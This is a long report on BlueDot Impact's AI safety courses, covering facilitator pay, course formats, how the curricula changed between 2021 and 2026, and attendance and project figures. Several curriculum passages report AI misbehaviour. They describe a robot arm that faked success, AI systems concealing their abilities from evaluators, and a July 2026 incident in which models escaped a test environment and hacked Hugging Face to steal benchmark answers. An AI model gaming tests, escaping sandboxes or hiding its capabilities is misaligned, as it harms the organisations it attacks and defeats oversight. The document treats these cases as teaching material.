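Ordinary facilitators could still take a single group alongside a full-time job. *Why facilitate?*, which BlueDot published under AI Safety Fundamentals, its name for its AI safety courses at the time, estimated the work at about five hours a week for 14 weeks. The first two weeks were training, each with two hours of independent study and a two-hour group discussion. The training covered how to lead a discussion, since BlueDot expected facilitators to know the subject already. Facilitators earned £1,180 for the whole course if they led one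 group and £9,640 if they led ten, which BlueDot estimated at £27 to £40 an hour.

By April 2026 the rate had gone up. BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator* lists $250 a session for the first group, or about $50 an hour, and $150 for each additional group because the preparation is already done. A facilitator with one AGI Strategy group earns $1,250 over the five sessions, and one with ten groups earns $8,000. BlueDot also pays $250 for one-to-one mentoring.

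BlueDot used to require facilitators to know the curriculum, have worked in a relevant area and speak fluent English. It now requires direct experience in the field and knowledge well beyond the course, and looks for people who write publicly about the subject and whose opinion others ask for. It also wants facilitators to scout for talented participants and help them find their next opportunity. It warns off anyone who sees the role as "low-effort passive income".

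A facilitator who spends 30 hours a week leading discussions has little time left for the research or policy work that makes them worth listening to. BlueDot Impact therefore recruits different kinds of people, including researchers who teach on the side and dedicated educators. Participants seem to want both expertise and good teaching. Those BlueDot Impact interviewed were impressed by facilitators who could name a relevant paper on the spot, but they also appreciated simpler things, such as having time to think, hearing their point summarised clearly, and being asked a question when they had not spoken for a while.

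### Five weeks or five days

BlueDot Impact recommends the five-day version of AGI Strategy to people who can clear a week and want to move fast, and the part-time version to people with other commitments.

Most employees would have to take leave to free up a week. Someone with 25 days of paid holiday a year would use a fifth of it, and a freelancer would lose a week's income. An employee could use only two and a half days of leave by taking a half-day each day and doing the remaining hour or so in the evening. The intensive technical course and the governance course are longer and harder to fit in. Both take six days, and the governance course needs six or seven hours a day, so an employee would need a full week off and part of a weekend.

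Call times are at least flexible. BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Safety*, an advert for people to lead five-day courses, describes demand for discussions at almost any time, day or night, from Monday to Friday. In theory, a person could work until five and study until ten or eleven five nights in a row, but the week would be miserable, and one late meeting would put them badly behind.

In 2026 a volunteer, Dillan, tried a lighter version with no connection to BlueDot. *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum* invited people to cover one unit a day from Monday 31 August to Friday 4 September. Two groups each met on Zoom for an hour a day, at 6pm and 7:30pm UK time. This halved the length of the call and meant participants didn't need to take leave, but they still had to read a whole unit every day.

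BlueDot tells applicants that the two formats "end in the same place", but it gives no figures to support this, and there are reasons to expect some difference. A new project at work or a family illness is less likely to interrupt a shorter course, and BlueDot thought that the extra week it added in June 2024 had probably lowered attendance. But a part-time participant who finds a reading confusing has several days to look into it. One person in Clifford's discussion wished they had always finished the readings more than 24 hours ahead and sent in their questions early, which is almost impossible when there is a call every day. One bad day also affects a fifth of an intensive course.

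People who cannot easily take leave will need the part-time format. Those who are between jobs, or whose employers are generous with leave, can choose either format, and the intensive one is probably safer for people who know they tend to start courses and not finish them.

### Context Week

BlueDot moved further from the part-time model when it brought 24 people to Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California, from Monday 31 August to Thursday 3 September 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes the event as a residential experiment. Anyone with an ordinary job needed four days off, plus time to travel.

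Some of the programme would be familiar to people who had taken an online course. Participants read about AI's capabilities and risks, discussed the material in small groups, wrote about the futures they wanted and compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI. They also debated positions assigned by the organisers, so even participants who agreed too much had to argue opposing sides, whether or not they believed them.

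Much of the rest was about careers. Participants wrote memos on their options, open questions and possible next steps, and received feedback on their plans. They discussed organisations working on AI safety and talked one-to-one with facilitators, people in the field and each other. BlueDot normally tries to match people of similar knowledge, but this group included both newcomers and people already working on AI safety. Mixing them is less risky when everyone is in the same building for four days, because a beginner can ask a basic question over lunch without holding up a discussion.

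Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman of BlueDot Impact presented the week as an experiment in "helping people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute". After the June 2024 alignment course, BlueDot Impact judged that participants picked up knowledge of the field very well, but that its work on their motivation and skills was only "okay, but not excellent". The career memos and personal conversations seem better suited to improving motivation and skills than more reading would have been.

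A residential week is also hard to offer to many people. At BlueDot's 2026 rates, one facilitator could take 24 people through AGI Strategy online, in three groups, for $2,750 in fees, without any of them having to leave home or miss a day's work. BlueDot has ended the experiment. People can still express interest through the application form, but BlueDot warns that they may not hear back.

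## How the curricula have changed since 2021

BlueDot still runs its discussion groups much as the Cambridge course did in 2021, but it has replaced almost all of the readings, some because participants rated them badly and others because advances in AI had made them outdated. One of the few to last is "What failure looks like", a 2019 essay in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways people might lose control of AI. It was a core reading in 2022 and still is in the version of AGI Strategy that AI Safety Montréal runs.

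### The alignment course up to 2023

Ngo still put the arguments first and the technical proposals second. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* gave each about half of the course. In the 2022 version, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, the arguments took three weeks. Participants began with what AGI would be and when it might arrive. One reading summarised a forecast that training neural networks as large as a human brain to do highly consequential work would probably become feasible within four decades. Ngo advised groups not to spend too much time discussing dates, because most of the course did not depend on them.

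The second week covered three ideas that still underlie much of the field. Reward misspecification happens when developers reward a stand-in for what they want, and the system earns the reward without doing the job. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, written by a facilitator, gives the example of a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grab a ball but instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it had succeeded. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers meant to teach it. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and resources. In the third week, participants read about how such systems might cause a catastrophe, for example by speeding up AI research until people could no longer keep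 up, or by behaving well only during training.

The second half began with learning from humans, which means training a system on people's examples or judgements. Participants then studied task decomposition, which breaks a job too big to check into pieces that people can check, and interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. The last week covered agent foundations, governance and careers.

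BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* kept this order but gave more room to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily judge. Its two units on this covered task decomposition and adversarial techniques, in which people or other AI systems look for faults in a model's behaviour. Governance became the default topic for week seven, with about 80 minutes of material, but groups could choose agent foundations instead, with about 100 minutes. The facilitator who wrote the summary preferred governance, but the group chose agent foundations.

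### The removal of agent foundations

By March 2024, BlueDot Impact had dropped agent foundations from its alignment course, where technical governance now came after interpretability. Agent foundations is theoretical research into how powerful goal-directed systems would behave. It draws on mathematics, philosophy and computer science, and most of it does not depend on how engineers build those systems.

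In December 2024 BlueDot Impact listed several areas that did not fit into an eight-week part-time course. They included agent foundations; shard theory, which treats an AI system as a bundle of competing impulses rather than as pursuing one goal; cooperative AI, which studies what happens when many AI systems interact; and model organisms of misalignment, which are small deceptive systems that researchers build to study safely.

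The best defence of the removal came from a commenter on Bernardi's *How educational courses help build fields* who regretted the decision enough to consider starting a replacement course. The commenter still called it quite reasonable, because slow theoretical work is less pressing if powerful AI is coming soon. The commenter added that most people on an introductory course would gain little from a week of it, and that it's a bad experience when much of the group wonders why they had to learn the material.

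The main argument on the other side, from BlueDot's own description of agent foundations, is that almost everything else in the course concerned neural networks like today's, and nobody knows whether developers will keep building AI that way. The field also lacks an agreed definition of alignment, which theoretical work might provide. After the June 2024 course, BlueDot Impact reported that one facilitator thought the course's techniques did not help people address the fundamental problems underlying alignment.

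The argument about beginners is stronger than the one about timing. Even if AI becomes powerful before anyone has solved these problems, the people working on it will still need to know what the problems are. But someone who has just learned what a neural network is will probably get more from a week on human feedback than from a week on theory. In 2023 the course already allowed for this by letting each group choose, and at least one group wanted the theory, according to its facilitator. The loss is greatest for the few participants who would have been good at theory, since a course made up mostly of methods that AI companies use will tend to prepare people for the kind of research those companies do.

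### How ratings shaped the 2024 courses

In 2024 BlueDot Impact cut the arguments for AGI risk from three weeks to two. BlueDot framed the third session around the question of why today's AI systems mostly do what people want. The session covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind much of the good behaviour of current chatbots, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. In 2022, the readings at that point in the course were about how misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe.

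Participants could rate every reading and video. Jones counted 6,118 ratings of core material from the March course, with an average of 4.35 out of 5. Videos were rated higher than text, and participants who gave very low ratings were about as likely to call something too easy as too hard. Because people disagreed in this way about the same resources, Jones decided against splitting the course by technical skill.

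The two worst-rated resources, at 3.7 each, were an article about the chipmaker Nvidia and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Staff removed the Nvidia article and asked for a better introduction to interpretability. They also looked for replacements for two other resources, on getting feedback and on trends in computing power, but found nothing better that taught the same points. Optional readings rarely had more than 20 readers, so Jones concluded that BlueDot should put most of its effort into the core ones.

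Ratings mainly led to replacements like these. The largest addition in June 2024 was a session on robustness, unlearning and control, added mainly because staff thought the course lacked this material. BlueDot Impact noted that researchers were actively working on robustness and unlearning and that participants had asked about both. Robustness means that a model keeps behaving safely when someone tries to trick it, and unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned, had not fit well in the governance session. The extra week also brought the course up to eight sessions, like most of BlueDot's others. At the same time, staff dropped the separate introductory week on machine learning, which people kept confusing with the icebreaker, and moved its key content into the first session.

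Every resource in the new session had an average rating above 4 out of 5. Participants thought AI control was the session's least relevant topic, and BlueDot Impact considered dropping it, partly because there were few good readings and later sessions did not build on it. BlueDot kept the topic and now lists control among the main techniques in its technical course.

In June, the session on mechanistic interpretability had the highest-rated resources but also drew the most complaints in the end-of-course feedback. Several people found the readings very hard, and more than one suggested spreading them over two sessions. Feedback from March suggests a partial explanation. Complaints then came especially from less technical groups, while many other participants named interpretability as one of the sessions they enjoyed most for its depth. People who gave up on a paper halfway may also have been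 less likely to rate it. If so, the average rating mostly reflects the views of those who could follow the material.

Only the session called "What is AI alignment?" averaged below 4. Some facilitators had also warned that the course did not make its focus on catastrophic risk clear enough. BlueDot agreed, blamed this session in particular, and rewrote it for October. A participant in that round described the rewritten session in *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*. The participant found a piece by Holden Karnofsky on how the world could stumble into an AI catastrophe "all too realistic" and was depressed by it, but "stepped away from the abyss" after reading the next piece, an essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic on how much good AI could do.

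### From project phase to Project Sprint

The 2021 course had an optional project, but BlueDot regards its March 2023 alignment course as its first real attempt at projects. Many of those projects were closer to career plans. By March 2024, staff wanted participants to do research, because they believed skills practised on one kind of task do not transfer easily to another.

BlueDot then regrouped participants by subject for the project phase, hoping that people with similar projects would help each other. But participants had to get used to new people and often a new meeting time, and several facilitators said the new groups were less engaged. In June, groups stayed together, and BlueDot provided templates for proposals and write-ups as well as examples of good projects. More people finished, but some still thought 20 hours was too little for a substantial piece of work, and wanted feedback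 from people who knew their subject and more help with engineering.

BlueDot Impact has since separated the project from the course. Participants in Technical AI Safety finish with a plan and can write a one-page summary of what they want to do. Those who want to build something can apply for the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint, which BlueDot describes as 30 hours of work on a direct contribution to research or engineering, with weekly mentoring from an expert.

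The mentor and the ten extra hours address the main complaints from 2024. But the sprint requires coding experience and a separate application, so it will not suit everyone who could have done a project before. The separate application also makes it easier to stop, because people who are unsure about doing research now have to decide to apply, whereas in 2024 they were already in a group with a project to start. BlueDot's July 2026 list had no equivalent for governance.

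### The governance course before 2025

By 2023 the governance track had become BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course*, which lasted eight weeks and was followed by projects. The first three weeks covered machine learning, the risks of advanced AI and the difficulty of making it safe. The course then moved from domestic rules to international ones.

The first step was regulation, including safety tests and security requirements for the developers of the most capable systems. But a government can only regulate developers within its reach, so the next week covered non-proliferation. Under this approach, a coalition of cautious countries would try to stay ahead of the rest by restricting exports of AI chips, protecting its secrets and attracting skilled immigrants. The lead would give the coalition time and influence to reduce the risk. The following week covered how to enlarge the coalition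 through treaties. Countries would need to check each other's compliance without giving away secrets, and one paper proposed doing this by monitoring the chips used for large training runs.

The reading list in *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* fit everything else into a single week, with only 60 minutes of reading split between OpenAI's charter, suggestions for companies, ideas for American policy, a research agenda and an essay on slowing down AI. The last week was about careers.

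BlueDot had written seven of the 23 readings for the five weeks on risks and the three main remedies, probably because introductory material that fitted the argument was hard to find. Jones had the same problem in 2024, when he wrote an introduction to scalable oversight because he could find no good alternative. But using BlueDot's own readings also meant that participants often learned about a policy from the organisation that had chosen to include it.

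BlueDot Impact last updated its governance course in April 2025, according to *Governance Course* (2025). By then it was preparing to replace all of its courses.

### The 2025 redesign

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot Impact took this as a sign that progress would not slow down and decided its courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming.

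Staff interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and read published work on strategy. They asked how soon AI would be capable enough to pose major risks, how much it would cost to keep such systems under control, and how quickly dangerous abilities would spread to people who might misuse them. They also asked whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting.

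The answers led to very different strategies. People who worried most about misuse tended to want central government control over how AI is trained and used. Those who worried most about concentrated power tended to favour spreading AI development widely and making society more resilient. BlueDot described this range without saying how many of the experts held each view.

It chose a framework with room for both. Defence in depth means protecting against a danger with several independent safeguards, so that when one fails, others are still in place. A nuclear reactor has a containment vessel as well as backup cooling, and an airliner has a second pilot as well as air traffic control. BlueDot proposed five layers for AI:

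| Layer | Purpose | Examples | People it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop reckless or hostile groups from building dangerous AI | Controls on computing power, regulation, treaties | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts |
| Detect | Find out what a system can do before it causes harm | Capability tests, interpretability, audits | Evaluators, interpretability researchers |
| Constrain | Keep a dangerous system under control | Alignment and control techniques, protection against misuse | Alignment researchers, control engineers |
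| Withstand | Make society harder to damage | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, crisis response | Security specialists, crisis responders |
| Adapt | Manage the social and economic changes | Economic policy, new institutions | Economists, philosophers |

BlueDot accepted that people would disagree fiercely about which AI systems count as dangerous, but thought they should argue about how thick each layer needs to be, not whether to have the layers at all.

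The framework is a sensible answer to disagreement among experts, because nobody has to know in advance which safeguard will work. It also suited an organisation that wanted to train many more kinds of people. The analogy with a reactor is weak, though, because layers only multiply protection if they fail independently, and an AI system, unlike a reactor, could try to get past them. A sufficiently capable system might defeat several layers in the same way, for instance by concealing its abilities from both the evaluators and the people controlling it. Interpretability research and control engineering therefore depend on each other more than separate layers imply.

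BlueDot planned to launch three levels of courses over the year starting in late 2025. The introductory course, The Future of AI, would be open to everyone. The second level would have four parallel tracks: AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Technical AI Safety for machine learning engineers, and Defensive Engineering for people building protective infrastructure. At the third level, specialists would design intensive courses on particular problems. BlueDot wanted to hire an expert for each track, who would also recruit people and help them find jobs.

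By July 2026, BlueDot had launched the introduction and three of the four tracks. Its course list did not include Defensive Engineering, and only the Project Sprint resembled an advanced course. BlueDot offered a 30-hour biosecurity course, which covers part of the "withstand" layer, but it had already taught that subject before the redesign, and it listed nothing similar on cybersecurity. This was a sizeable gap because the plan depended on having people at every layer.

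### Technical AI Safety today

The technical course spends much less time on whether AI is dangerous, since BlueDot recommends taking AGI Strategy first. Its six units, in the version that BlueDot Impact had online in May 2026, are mostly about what developers can do:

| Week | 2022 | 2023 | Mid-2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI | AGI | AI and the years ahead | The technical challenge |
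| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Reward misspecification, instrumental convergence | What is AI alignment? | Training safer models |
| 3 | Threats and types of solution | Goal misgeneralisation | Human or AI feedback | Detecting danger |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Task decomposition | Scalable oversight | Understanding AI |
| 5 | Task decomposition | Adversarial techniques | Robustness, unlearning and control | Minimising harm |
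| 6 | Interpretability | Interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Start contributing |
| 7 | Agent foundations, governance, careers | Governance or agent foundations | Technical governance | |
| 8 | | | Contributing to AI safety | |

The unit on training starts with training data, an earlier stage than the old sessions on feedback started with. A participant's summary of BlueDot Impact's 2025 course mentions data filtering and an Anthropic study of how a small amount of poisoned data can affect models of any size. The summary also covers constitutional AI, in which developers train a model against a written set of principles.

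Most of a unit now covers evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Participants spend an hour and 40 minutes on the methods and can then study how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta tests its models. They could not have done much of this in 2022, because companies had published far less about their safety testing.

The unit on minimising harm starts from the assumption that training will sometimes fail. AI control and defence in depth both rest on this assumption, so control fits more naturally here than it did in the 2024 curriculum. Interpretability has kept its own unit, with about two and a half hours of material, despite earlier complaints about its difficulty. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer's account, credits that unit with changing what the engineer works on.

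### Frontier AI Governance today

The old governance course followed one path, from regulation to treaties. In the new one, participants compare rival strategies, and each unit has an exercise that uses the reading.

In May 2026, BlueDot Impact still marked three of the five lessons in the course's unit on contested questions as work in progress, including one on the prospects for international AI governance and one on how much direct control governments should have over AGI. BlueDot updated the course in September, and AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course* gives the new outline.

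In the first unit, participants learn to read evidence about frontier AI, such as the system cards in which companies report a new model's abilities and risks, and write a short briefing for a decision-maker. In BlueDot Impact's *Independent Evaluations*, they compare three current models on several benchmarks, see how the ranking changes with the test, and consider whether the results should change a governance decision. The second unit covers who has power over frontier AI and what each of them depends on. In the third, participants study competing proposals, from treaties to private auditing, and make the strongest case they can for a view they disagree with. They then test a proposal against the possibility that AI will greatly speed up AI research.

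In the fifth unit, each group chooses one of two debates. The first is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* starts from the view that it is too late to ask whether such models should exist, since good ones are already widespread. It warns that people can easily find versions with the safeguards removed, but describes the benefits for the economy, for privacy and for reducing the power of the leading companies.

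The other debate is about slowing down AI development, which was the subject of one of several essays in 2023. For BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, participants read four kinds of proposal or commitment: an open letter, a company's conditional promise, OpenAI's account of what it had done, and a draft treaty. In the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Participants then consider whether it makes sense for one company to hold back if the others don't, who would have the authority to let a company proceed, and whether their preferred mechanism would delay the benefits of AI.

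The final unit is BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, a long written exercise. Participants write down what they now believe, what needs doing, and what they could contribute. They have to name the one thing they would work on if they could do only one thing for six months, and say how they would spend a $1 million grant. They finish with an action for the next 30 days and a six-month plan, and the rest of the group looks for the strongest argument that the plan is wrong. BlueDot had moved away from career planning as a project in 2024, but it has returned as the main product of the last week.

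### How AGI Strategy changed in 2026

AGI Strategy changed a great deal between the copy that BlueDot Impact had online on 2 April 2026 and the one from 27 September.

In April, the fourth unit of BlueDot Impact's course was still called "Defence in Depth", but it covered three layers instead of five: prevent, constrain and withstand. Some material from the missing layers had moved into optional reading. An explainer on safety evaluations, which belonged to "detect", was now optional under "constrain", and pieces on how society might adapt were optional under "withstand", which had only one required resource. The "prevent" lesson paired an open letter calling for an international treaty with "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to AGI. The course probably dropped the other layers because a five-hour week leaves little room for all five.

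By September the heading was gone too, and the unit covered strategies for the transition to AGI. Participants now compared whole plans instead of going through a list of safeguards. The main plan is Plan A from *AI 2040*, a set of proposals that Larsen and colleagues published in 2026. AI Safety Montréal's reading list includes it with a comparison of alternatives and two critiques, one of them by Ngo, who designed the original course.

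BlueDot Impact's unit on harm changed as well. In April, participants surveyed possible threats and then chose from four: power concentration, gradual disempowerment, catastrophic pandemics and critical infrastructure collapse. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government. In September, the unit had lessons on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, followed by one that brought the arguments together. Gradual disempowerment and infrastructure collapse no longer had their own lessons.

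Two other new lessons followed events in AI closely. The first unit now ends with one called "Responding to the Hugging Face incident". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for others to use. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recounts how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the benchmark they were being tested on. It was the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* adds that this happened during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, that the environment was supposed to have no internet access, and that the attack used a previously unknown software flaw.

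The incident makes a good teaching case. As in the example of the robot arm and the ball, the models found a way to score well without doing the task, but this time the shortcut went through another company's computers. The incident also illustrates both why AI systems misbehave and how companies and governments should respond, which the older courses taught weeks apart. The governance course uses it as a case study too.

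The other new lesson covers pacing, meaning deliberate limits on how fast companies develop more capable AI. In April the nearest equivalent was the half-hour on preventing dangerous training. The employees' letter came out in late July, and by the end of September pacing was part of the course that most BlueDot students take first. Few university courses could change that quickly, but a syllabus built around this summer's events may become outdated just as quickly, and participants in different intakes may learn noticeably different things under the same course name.

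The AI timelines in the core readings have also become much shorter. In 2022, participants read a forecast measured in decades, and Ngo advised them not to dwell on it. The 2026 list includes the article "The case for AGI by 2030".

### Whether the courses teach one view of the risk

BlueDot's courses promote particular views about AI rather than neutrally surveying opinions. In its review of the June 2024 course, BlueDot listed as common failures that participants did not grasp the impact of catastrophic risks and that they misunderstood "which parts of AI safety we think people should be motivated to work on". When one participant in a hundred complained in March 2024 that BlueDot focused too much on careers, Jones replied that getting people into technical safety work was part of the purpose and would stay.

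BlueDot Impact deliberately keeps its governance course narrow, excluding algorithmic bias, fairness and most of the social effects of current AI. That is reasonable for a 40-hour course, but someone who thinks present harms deserve more attention than future ones will not find a proponent arguing that view at length.

Participants have room to disagree. Ngo's 2022 discussion questions already included one on the most plausible ways AGI might fail to arrive or to transform the world. The current governance readings include Nora Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" and a paper on the social effects of open models, and AGI Strategy has a lesson on objections. The exercise in which participants argue for a view they reject is probably more valuable than any of these, because they cannot complete it by skimming.

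But most of this disagreement is about what to do. The AGI Strategy reading list includes several critics of particular plans but no obvious counterpart to "The case for AGI by 2030" from someone who thinks AGI is distant or will be easy to control. The Hugging Face incident has made it harder to dismiss the danger altogether, but people who accept that AI systems can escape a test and attack a company still disagree about whether this leads to catastrophe. A strong optimistic essay would give groups more to argue about. Jones found in 2024 that BlueDot participants agreed with each other too much.

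### The United States and everywhere else

After the June 2024 alignment course, some participants and a facilitator told BlueDot Impact that the governance session had become quite US-centred, or had led people to assume that Russia was a bad actor. BlueDot now tells applicants that its Frontier AI Governance course "draws heavily on US examples", alongside material on the UK, the EU, China and international coordination.

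Some of this is justified, because many of the leading AI companies are American and a decision in Washington can affect everyone else. The required reading also includes a paper on how China views AI risks. The careers material is harder to justify. In 2023, participants had separate readings on US, European and China-focused policy careers. AI Safety Montréal's list for the 2026 version has three core readings on careers. The first is a guide to the US policy landscape, and none is specifically about Europe or China. The unit does list fellowships outside the US, including the Talos Network's in Europe. Local groups have begun to cover other countries. The *Canadian AI Policy Course*, for example, treats BlueDot's governance course as the minimum background.

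A related worry is that the courses take for granted institutions that much of the world lacks. The "prevent" layer needs governments that can regulate computing power, and the "detect" layer needs organisations with the skill and access to test frontier models. Only a few countries have both. In early 2026, one of the optional readings on resilience was about the US federal government's ability to respond to AI emergencies.

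*Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, by a participant who works on science and innovation in Nigeria, praises the course most for treating AGI as a matter of incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity, as well as technology. BlueDot promises that governance participants will examine how institutions and political context affect what can work in different places. In the final exercise they consider where they live, with Nairobi and Beijing among the examples, but only as one item in a list of personal strengths and constraints. This helps someone in Nairobi decide what to do next, but it is less useful for deciding what the Kenyan government should do about AI systems built on another continent.

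The "withstand" layer is probably the most useful of the five for a country with no frontier developers, because such a country can prepare for pandemics and cyberattacks whoever builds the AI. BlueDot has covered this layer rather little. AGI Strategy included half an hour on it in April, and the Defensive Engineering course that would have covered it in depth was still missing in July. The September readings include a piece on biosecurity, and the separate biosecurity course goes much further, but there is less material for a participant who wants to protect a hospital or a power grid.

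## Attendance, projects and completion rates

BlueDot has never had one standard measure of course completion. For its alignment courses of 2023 and 2024, it mostly reported the share of participants who attended the last taught session, just before project work began, and the share who submitted a project. Attendance at every session would be a stricter measure, but the closest available figure is the share who missed at most one. BlueDot also awards certificates, and the requirements for them have differed between courses.

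These measures can give different results for the same person. A civil servant on the March 2024 alignment course might have attended six of the seven taught sessions, including the last, and then had no time for a project. She would count as finishing the course if that means attending the last taught session, but not if it means submitting a project or attending every week. She would probably still have received a certificate. Someone who missed the last taught session but submitted a project would lower the attendance figure and raise the project figure.

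According to Jones, participants in that round could earn a certificate by attending almost all the taught sessions, or by attending most of them and submitting a project of at least moderate quality. Staff settled on this rule rather late, after participants had started asking, and Jones thought announcing it earlier might have motivated people. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course* promised a certificate to anyone who finished the taught phase. Its *AI Governance Fast-Track*, a one-week course of about 15 hours, required participants to attend all five discussions and do the independent study. AGI Strategy now offers a certificate to participants who "complete the course", but its course page does not define completion. A count of certificates across these courses would therefore include people who had met quite different standards.

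### What the attendance policy requires

BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, from the older AI Safety Fundamentals website, tells participants "you've got to be at each discussion every week". They must do the required reading and exercises beforehand, arrive on time and participate actively. Anyone who can't make their usual time should switch to another group that week, in advance if possible so that facilitators can plan. Anyone who misses the week should ask their facilitator to help them catch up. BlueDot may send a formal written warning to people who break the policy, and says it will remove them only very rarely, after considering illness, emergencies and other circumstances.

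According to Jones, only about 30% of participants in the March 2024 course missed no more than one session. This measure is strict in that it includes project sessions and counts a missed session as an absence even if the person made it up with another group later in the week. But it stopped counting absences once a person withdrew, so someone who left in the second week could have fewer on record than someone who stayed to the end.

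BlueDot tried stricter enforcement in the same round, with the automatic rule that removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row, but it had no obvious effect. Jones expected absences to fall sharply at the third project session, since by then the rule should have removed everyone who had skipped the first two, but they fell by only 3%. This was a poor test of the idea, because the software fault that sent removal emails to the wrong people may also have left some people on the course whom the rule should have removed. Jones still thought a working version would help, and noted that very few people complained after BlueDot removed them for sessions they really had missed.

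The Centre for Effective Altruism runs similar discussion programmes, and its *Attendance* policy gives the facilitator the final say on whether someone who has missed three or more sessions can stay. This takes more time than an automatic rule, but a facilitator may know that a participant has a sick child, or that they have simply lost interest.

Working professionals attended more reliably than students. In March 2024 they attended an average of 7.6 sessions, out of 11 plus an icebreaker, compared with 5.9 for undergraduates and 4.5 for the few high-school students BlueDot had accepted as an experiment. Excluding professionals who never attended, their average was 8.5. Professionals also missed fewer of the sessions they were due to attend, 1.8 each compared with 3.2 for undergraduates. Jones suggested that people with jobs have more regular weeks and more practice at turning up on time,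 and that a professional who signs up for an online course may be more serious about it than the average undergraduate. BlueDot's overall rates include all these groups, so they probably understate professionals' attendance somewhat.

### The figures for 2023 and 2024

BlueDot's fullest figures cover three rounds of the alignment course. Its course on pandemics, which used the same format, gives a fourth set:

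| Course | Attended last taught session | Attended last project session | Submitted a project | Submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | not given | 17% | not given |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | 35% | 25% | not given |
| Alignment, March 2024 | 74%, later given as 71% | 39% | 36% | 15% |
| Alignment, June 2024 | 67% | not given | 50% | 28% |

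The 44% is the least reliable number in the table. BlueDot Impact was not tracking attendance at the start of 2023, and participants' own reports were patchy. In 2022 it had relied on facilitators to fill in a form after each session, but they mostly didn't. Jones calls the 44% a best estimate, and elsewhere says that BlueDot has no attendance data from an earlier alignment course to compare with March 2024. Attendance may well have improved a great deal between the two rounds, but any estimate of how much is largely guesswork.

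The March 2024 figures also conflict. In a July review, Jones reported that 74% of participants attended session 7, the last taught session, and 54% attended session 8, when project work began. In October, Jones wrote that 71% had attended session 8 in the March round, compared with 67% in the June round. Session 8 was a taught session in June, so the October review probably compared the last taught session of each round and used a revised figure for March. If so, attendance at the last taught session fell by between four and seven percentage points.

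Jones blamed the extra week that BlueDot had added in June. That probably explains some of the fall, but attendance in March had dropped by only one point between the last two taught sessions, from 75% to 74%, so another week at that rate would not have lowered attendance by four points. The fall might also be due to chance. If each round had about 300 participants, a little below the 342 whom BlueDot accepted in 2022, a four-point difference could easily arise between two identical courses.

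The same can't be said of projects. The share of participants who submitted one rose from 36% to 50%, which would be an unlikely accident with groups of that size. Judges also rated more of the submissions as high-quality, 56% compared with 42%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all participants who produced a high-quality project:

- March 2024: 0.36 × 0.42 = about 15%
- June 2024: 0.50 × 0.56 = 28%

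The two improvements contributed about equally. The June result would have been 21% if the submission rate alone had risen, and 20% if quality alone had risen.

BlueDot got this result by getting a much larger share of the people who finished the taught phase to submit a project. The number of projects submitted in March was about half the number of people at the last taught session, and in June it was about three-quarters. Fewer people stayed to the end of the taught phase in June than in March.

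### Why more people submitted projects

The early 2023 course is a poor baseline for projects as well as attendance, because many of its projects were closer to career plans than to research. The rise from 17% to 36% is therefore between two different tasks, and the later one was probably harder. By March 2024, BlueDot was also publishing more about the projects in advance, and it had participants think of an idea as an exercise before the last taught session.

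Participants in March could also apply to BlueDot for grants of £50 to £2,000 to cover direct costs such as computing time. BlueDot approved 93% of applications and usually decided within hours. The median grant was £200, and Jones expected the whole scheme to cost about £2,250. Most applicants said that without the money they would have dropped the project or done a much more limited one. Applicants had some reason to say this, but two of the round's prize-winning projects came out of the scheme. The scheme also helped at least one participant who never applied. This person had assumed that running some openly available AI models would cost thousands of pounds, but worked out while considering a grant that it would cost about £10.

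Many people stopped attending when the taught sessions ended. Attendance fell by 20 percentage points in a week, just as BlueDot moved everyone into new groups, and one facilitator said the new groups had a much higher dropout rate. However, some participants who seemed to have left were still working. A few met one-to-one with their facilitator instead, and others skipped sessions to spend the time on their project.

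For June, BlueDot kept groups together and provided templates and sample projects. It also had participants set explicit goals for each week of the project, checked whether they had met them, and gave clearer instructions for reviewing each other's work.

Each of these could plausibly have helped. Before June, participants' most common question about projects was whether BlueDot Impact had any good examples, and it had none for the alignment course. The people BlueDot Impact interviewed during the June course were still anxious about their projects. One worried that the work had to involve machine learning engineering, though an explainer or a policy analysis would have been fine. Several liked the proposal template and said that filling it in had led them to better ideas.

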